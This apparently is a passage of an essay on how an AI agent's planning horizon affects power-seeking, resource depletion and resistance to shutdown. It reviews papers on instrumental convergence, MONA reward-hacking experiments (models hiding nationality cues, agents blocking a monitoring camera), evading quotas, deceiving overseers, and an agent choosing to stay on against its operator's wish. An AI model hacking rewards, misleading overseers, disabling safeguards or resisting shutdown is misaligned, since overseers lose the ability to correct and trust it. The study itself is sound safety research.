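Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step and can give up ten steps of reward to gain control of something that doubles its reward from then on, such as a second well. The trade is worthwhile only if 2 × γ^10 is more than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above 0.933, or an effective horizon longer than about 15 steps.

A longer horizon also gives the agent a much stronger reason to resist being switched off. If the farmer plans to switch it off after 50 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 and steady earnings stands to lose about 0.5% of its discounted future earnings, while one with γ = 0.99 stands to lose about 60%.

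By Clark's rule, an agent conserves a stock that grows by 5% a step only if γ is above 0.952. In this example, every γ high enough to save the stock also makes the takeover worthwhile. If the takeover took 20 steps, however, it would be worthwhile only if γ were above 0.966, so an agent with γ = 0.96 would conserve the stock without attempting a takeover. But a more capable agent can gain control faster, and a slower-growing stock needs a higher γ, so designers cannot count on such a γ existing.

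Limiting the agent's long-range planning to what it can forecast does not solve the problem either. The pump agent cannot forecast the price of wheat on day 100, but it can forecast that two wells will yield more than one and that it will earn nothing once it is switched off. Resources and lasting control are coarse quantities that change as slowly as the water level, so the agent can forecast them too.

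### Do agents seek power by default?

Money, computing power and a longer life help with many goals. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals, and they disagree about whether advanced agents would pursue power for this reason.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considered an agent whose goals nobody knows. He defined its power as the range of outcomes, including gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take one option than another if the first lets it achieve everything the second does and more.

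Many pairs of options cannot be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will take the first option, because a certain good result is better than a five-in-six chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second, because a half chance of getting it is better than a third.

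Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power may predict little about an agent in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from total control and pursuing power is risky. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would be attractive under almost any goal. The agents he considers care about final outcomes, however late they come. An agent that counts only the next five steps would have no reason to want control that takes 50 steps to gain.

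Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the usefulness of power is not enough to predict a catastrophe. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that agents will want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

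Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their example, an agent can either enter a room with several states to move between or shut down for good. For any assignment of rewards to the states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour entering the room as favour shutting down. This holds at every γ below 1, although at γ = 0 the two options always tie because the agent gives no weight to where it goes next. Turner's group also conjectured that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. That conjecture links long horizons directly to power-seeking, but the theorem does not prove it.

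Thorstad argues that counting swapped rewards tells us little about the rewards an actual agent will have. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose to go there. If they would, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Otherwise, the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents want.

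Thorstad also reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused when he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. The answer shows that the model could state the right reasons, but that is weaker evidence of what an agent would do.

Tarsney's bank example works because he has several goals that restrain one another. A pump agent rewarded only for the water level on day 1,000 has no other goals to restrain it. His reassurance therefore applies least to agents designed with a single long-run goal. Tarsney also observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

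### Are middling horizons the worst?

Shortening an agent's horizon may make it more dangerous before it makes it safer. An argument from AI safety forums starts with an agent whose objective matches what people want and that does best with an unlimited horizon. As its horizon shrinks, it uses up more resources for present prosperity. The harm falls only when the agent is too short-sighted to carry out anything very destructive and people can control it easily. How short the horizon must be for this depends on the agent's abilities, since a very capable one might do great damage within hours.

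A fishing example can produce this pattern. A stock of 100 grows by 5% a step, up to a maximum of 100, and the agent's boat can take only 4 a step, which is less than the amount that regrows. If the agent spends 20 and skips fishing for one step, it gets a fleet that can take 20 a step.

| γ | Effective horizon | What the agent does | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | Keeps the boat and takes 4 a step | Stays at 100 |
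| 0.9 | 10 steps | Buys the fleet and takes all it can | Empty after step 7 |
| 0.96 | 25 steps | Keeps the boat and takes 4 a step | Stays at 100 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | Buys the fleet and takes 4.76 a step | Stays at 100 |

The agent destroys the stock when γ is between about 0.62 and 0.945 (effective horizons of about 2.7 to 18 steps). With a shorter horizon, the agent can't recover the cost of the fleet in time, and with a longer one, the living stock is worth more than the catch. At γ = 0.98, the agent acquires the same fleet as the destructive agent but uses it sustainably.

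The short-horizon agent is harmless here only because it starts without the means to do harm. In the earlier stock example, every agent could take 10 a step from the beginning, and the agent that counted only the current step emptied the stock fastest. So the forum argument applies to agents that must prepare before they can do damage. It doesn't show that a short-horizon agent is safe when its owners have already given it a fleet.

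The argument also assumes a good objective. If the agent were rewarded for reported catches instead of real ones, a longer horizon would give it more time to profit from falsifying the reports. Even with a fixed objective, a longer horizon does not always improve the result. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a three-step problem in which a one-step agent earns 91, the best possible total, and a two-step agent earns −91. This proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

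### Three ways to restore foresight

Designers can have people judge each step, limit particular quantities, or add a long-run term to the agent's objective, instead of lengthening the horizon for everything.

| Method | Who must foresee the harm | What happens if they miss it | What the agent gains a reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | The overseer | The agent causes the harm whenever that pays now | Raise its present score, even by misleading the overseer |
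| Fixed limits | Whoever sets the limits | The agent keeps within the limits and causes the harm anyway | Get round a limit if that pays within its horizon |
| Long-run objective | The designers and the agent's world model | The agent plans for the wrong future | Protect whatever serves the objective, possibly including itself |

### Approval of each step

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. They were most concerned with hacks that take several steps, because a person may see nothing wrong with any single step.

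The agent's reward for each action combines the immediate result with the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximises only this present reward, so the agent never learns to set something up now for a later benefit unless the overseer already thinks the set-up is a good idea.

Suppose that on the farm, pumping 80 cubic metres a day instead of 30 adds €20 to the crop's value. The farmer expects to lose €50,000 if the well loses its 5,000 cubic metres, so he charges the agent €10 for each cubic metre of decline. Pumping 80 then scores €480 less than pumping 30, and even an agent with γ = 0 will pump 30. Pumping 30 would still be the right choice if the farmer's estimate were up to 25 times too high. If the farmer doesn't know that the well is falling, he sets no charge and the agent pumps 80.

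The approval score serves the same purpose as a planner's end value, but it comes from a person's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the scores matched the true long-run value of each step, an agent that optimised only for the current step would act as well as possible over the whole task. If the scores came from an expert's expected results, the agent would get at least as much reward as the expert.

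They also proved that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control its present state and reward but not later ones. But it can still gain by misleading the person who gives the score. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme case of an agent with an incentive to alter its overseer's brain chemistry. Separating the score from the action is difficult, because an overseer has to learn about an action to judge it. If an agent proposes to write a novel full of propaganda for AI, the overseer has to read the novel to judge its effects, and may be persuaded by it.

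#### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.

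In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues to nationality in its wording. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and questioned the same finances when the applicant was English. The MONA model did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

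The third was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while the one-step agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With noisier approval scores, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, at some horizons they performed well without hacking.

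The language-model tasks had only two steps, and none of the three settings involved a stock that ran down. The experiments show that approval can remove an incentive for multi-step cheating, but not that overseers will foresee a slow harm.

Overseers also cannot safely improve their foresight by observing actual outcomes. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval score. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the hacking returned. They warn that a prediction market could cause a similar problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high reward without considering whether anyone wanted that outcome.

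This restriction does less harm for coarse quantities than for most others. A farmer can calculate from the pumping and rainfall how much water the well will lose, without a powerful forecaster or a trial run. An overseer can't judge a change to a large program with such a simple calculation.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with imperfect approval. In the original team's published results for a neural-network version of the box task, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with exact approval led to hacking in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact scores with the output of simple models trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The best version never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

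Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero hacking rate is weak evidence of safety. The experiment does not show whether longer training would restore the useful behaviour or bring back the hacking.

#### The agent must still think ahead

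To get a long-sighted person's approval, an agent has to predict which steps that person will approve. Suppose a programmer scores each proposed feature by how many users they expect it to bring over the next year. The agent may learn to forecast user numbers itself, and training would then have produced the long-range reasoning that the short horizon seemed to rule out.

In a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith accepts that such an agent reasons about the future but denies that it must care what happens then. He imagines a person who asks an AI for a legal and ethical plan to make a billion dollars within a year. The person could not devise the plan but can recognise good next steps, and the AI cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion. Its best strategy is to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion dollars. If it can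 fool the person, the result is a plan that looks good but fails, not one designed to take control.

Carlsmith lists several reasons why this may not be enough:

- People may be unable to check the steps of the hardest tasks.
- Developers may be unable to make an agent care only about the short term.
- Someone could easily turn a capable short-term agent into a long-term one.
- Developers may find it more profitable to train agents on long-term goals directly.

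Agents with no concern for the future might also act as if they had some. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 from its successor. An agent that counts only its own points should press it. But if it believes that its predecessors reasoned as it does, it may take its own restraint as evidence that they refrained too. If they all refrain, each gives up 1 point and avoids losing 10. Such reasoning could lead an agent to spare a well for its successors, but it could also lead an agent to deceive its overseers now so that later versions benefit.

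A different weakness matters more for slow harms. If the pump agent discovers that the well is leaking through a crack the farmer doesn't know about, the agent has no reason to act. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain its proposals before the overseer scores them. The agent could then tell the farmer about the crack, but it would also have more chances to persuade the farmer of something false.

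### Limits on coarse quantities

Avoiding a slow harm may require much less steering than reaching an ambitious goal. Carlsmith notes that far more possible futures have safe drinking water next year than have a particular company making a billion dollars. A fixed limit can rule out bad futures and leave the agent free to choose among the rest.

For example, a quota of 4.76 a step keeps the stock at 100 for the five-step planner, which could otherwise take 10 a step. The planner doesn't need a longer horizon or any understanding of why the quota exists.

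The person setting the quota does need that understanding. If the stock grows by 3% a step instead of the assumed 5%, a planner that takes the full quota empties it in about 32 steps. A minimum stock level is safer. If the agent must leave at least 95.24 units after each take, it can take only about 2.9 a step when growth is 3%. The rule corrects for a wrong growth rate, but someone has to measure the stock accurately.

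Farquhar and colleagues discuss limiting what an agent can do as an alternative to MONA. For example, an agent that manages a data centre's workload can have complete freedom within a safe operating range. They think this works only in well-understood settings, because an agent in the real world usually has many ways to do the same thing, and designers will not think of them all.

That objection is weaker for a limit on a total than for a ban on particular actions. Every way of draining the well lowers the water level, so a limit on the level covers methods that nobody listed. That limit does not prevent other harms, such as salt building up in the soil.

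A limit gives the agent no reason to value the distant future, but it does give the agent a reason to get around the limit. The five-step planner would gain up to 5.24 units a step by evading its quota. If it could disable the meter in a single step, doing so would be worthwhile even within its short planning window. The camera in the box experiment was this kind of safeguard, and the agents that looked further ahead learned to block it, so the meter has to be out of the agent's reach.

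### A long-run term in the agent's own objective

Designers can also include the slow quantity itself in the agent's objective. The five-step planner with a penalty for missing stock did this for one quantity while keeping its short window. But if a neighbour draws on the same stock, each unit the neighbour takes adds to the agent's penalty, which gives the agent a new incentive to block the neighbour's pump if it can do so within five steps.

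Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a much broader objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their agent tries to preserve people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals they have. For each person, it estimates the probability of reaching each possible goal, raises each probability to a power such as 2, adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm.

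If a full well lets the farmer choose with certainty among wheat, vegetables, livestock and selling the water, the farmer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If a dry well leaves only one possibility, the farmer has 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable choices, so two certain options give 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, gives 0.

The agent adds up this power across people and over time, giving extra weight to those who have little. Heitzig and Potham expect it to avoid irreversible changes and to use resources sustainably. They also have it choose better actions with higher probability, instead of always taking the best one, to reduce the danger of over-optimizing a flawed measure.

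The proposal still relies on a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the farmer's loss of choices 100 days from now has almost no weight. If γ is close to 1, the agent has a reason to preserve the well and anything else it predicts will preserve people's choices. Its world model must include groundwater, because no overseer or quota will catch the omission.

Heitzig and Potham want the agent to have incentives to follow orders and accept correction, but also to protect itself from harm and disempowerment. These incentives can conflict. Suppose the farmer wants to switch the agent off, and the agent predicts that the well will run dry without it. By that forecast, switching it off gives the farmer what they want today but takes away several choices later. An agent that relies on its own forecast to weigh the two may decide to stay on, even if the forecast is wrong.
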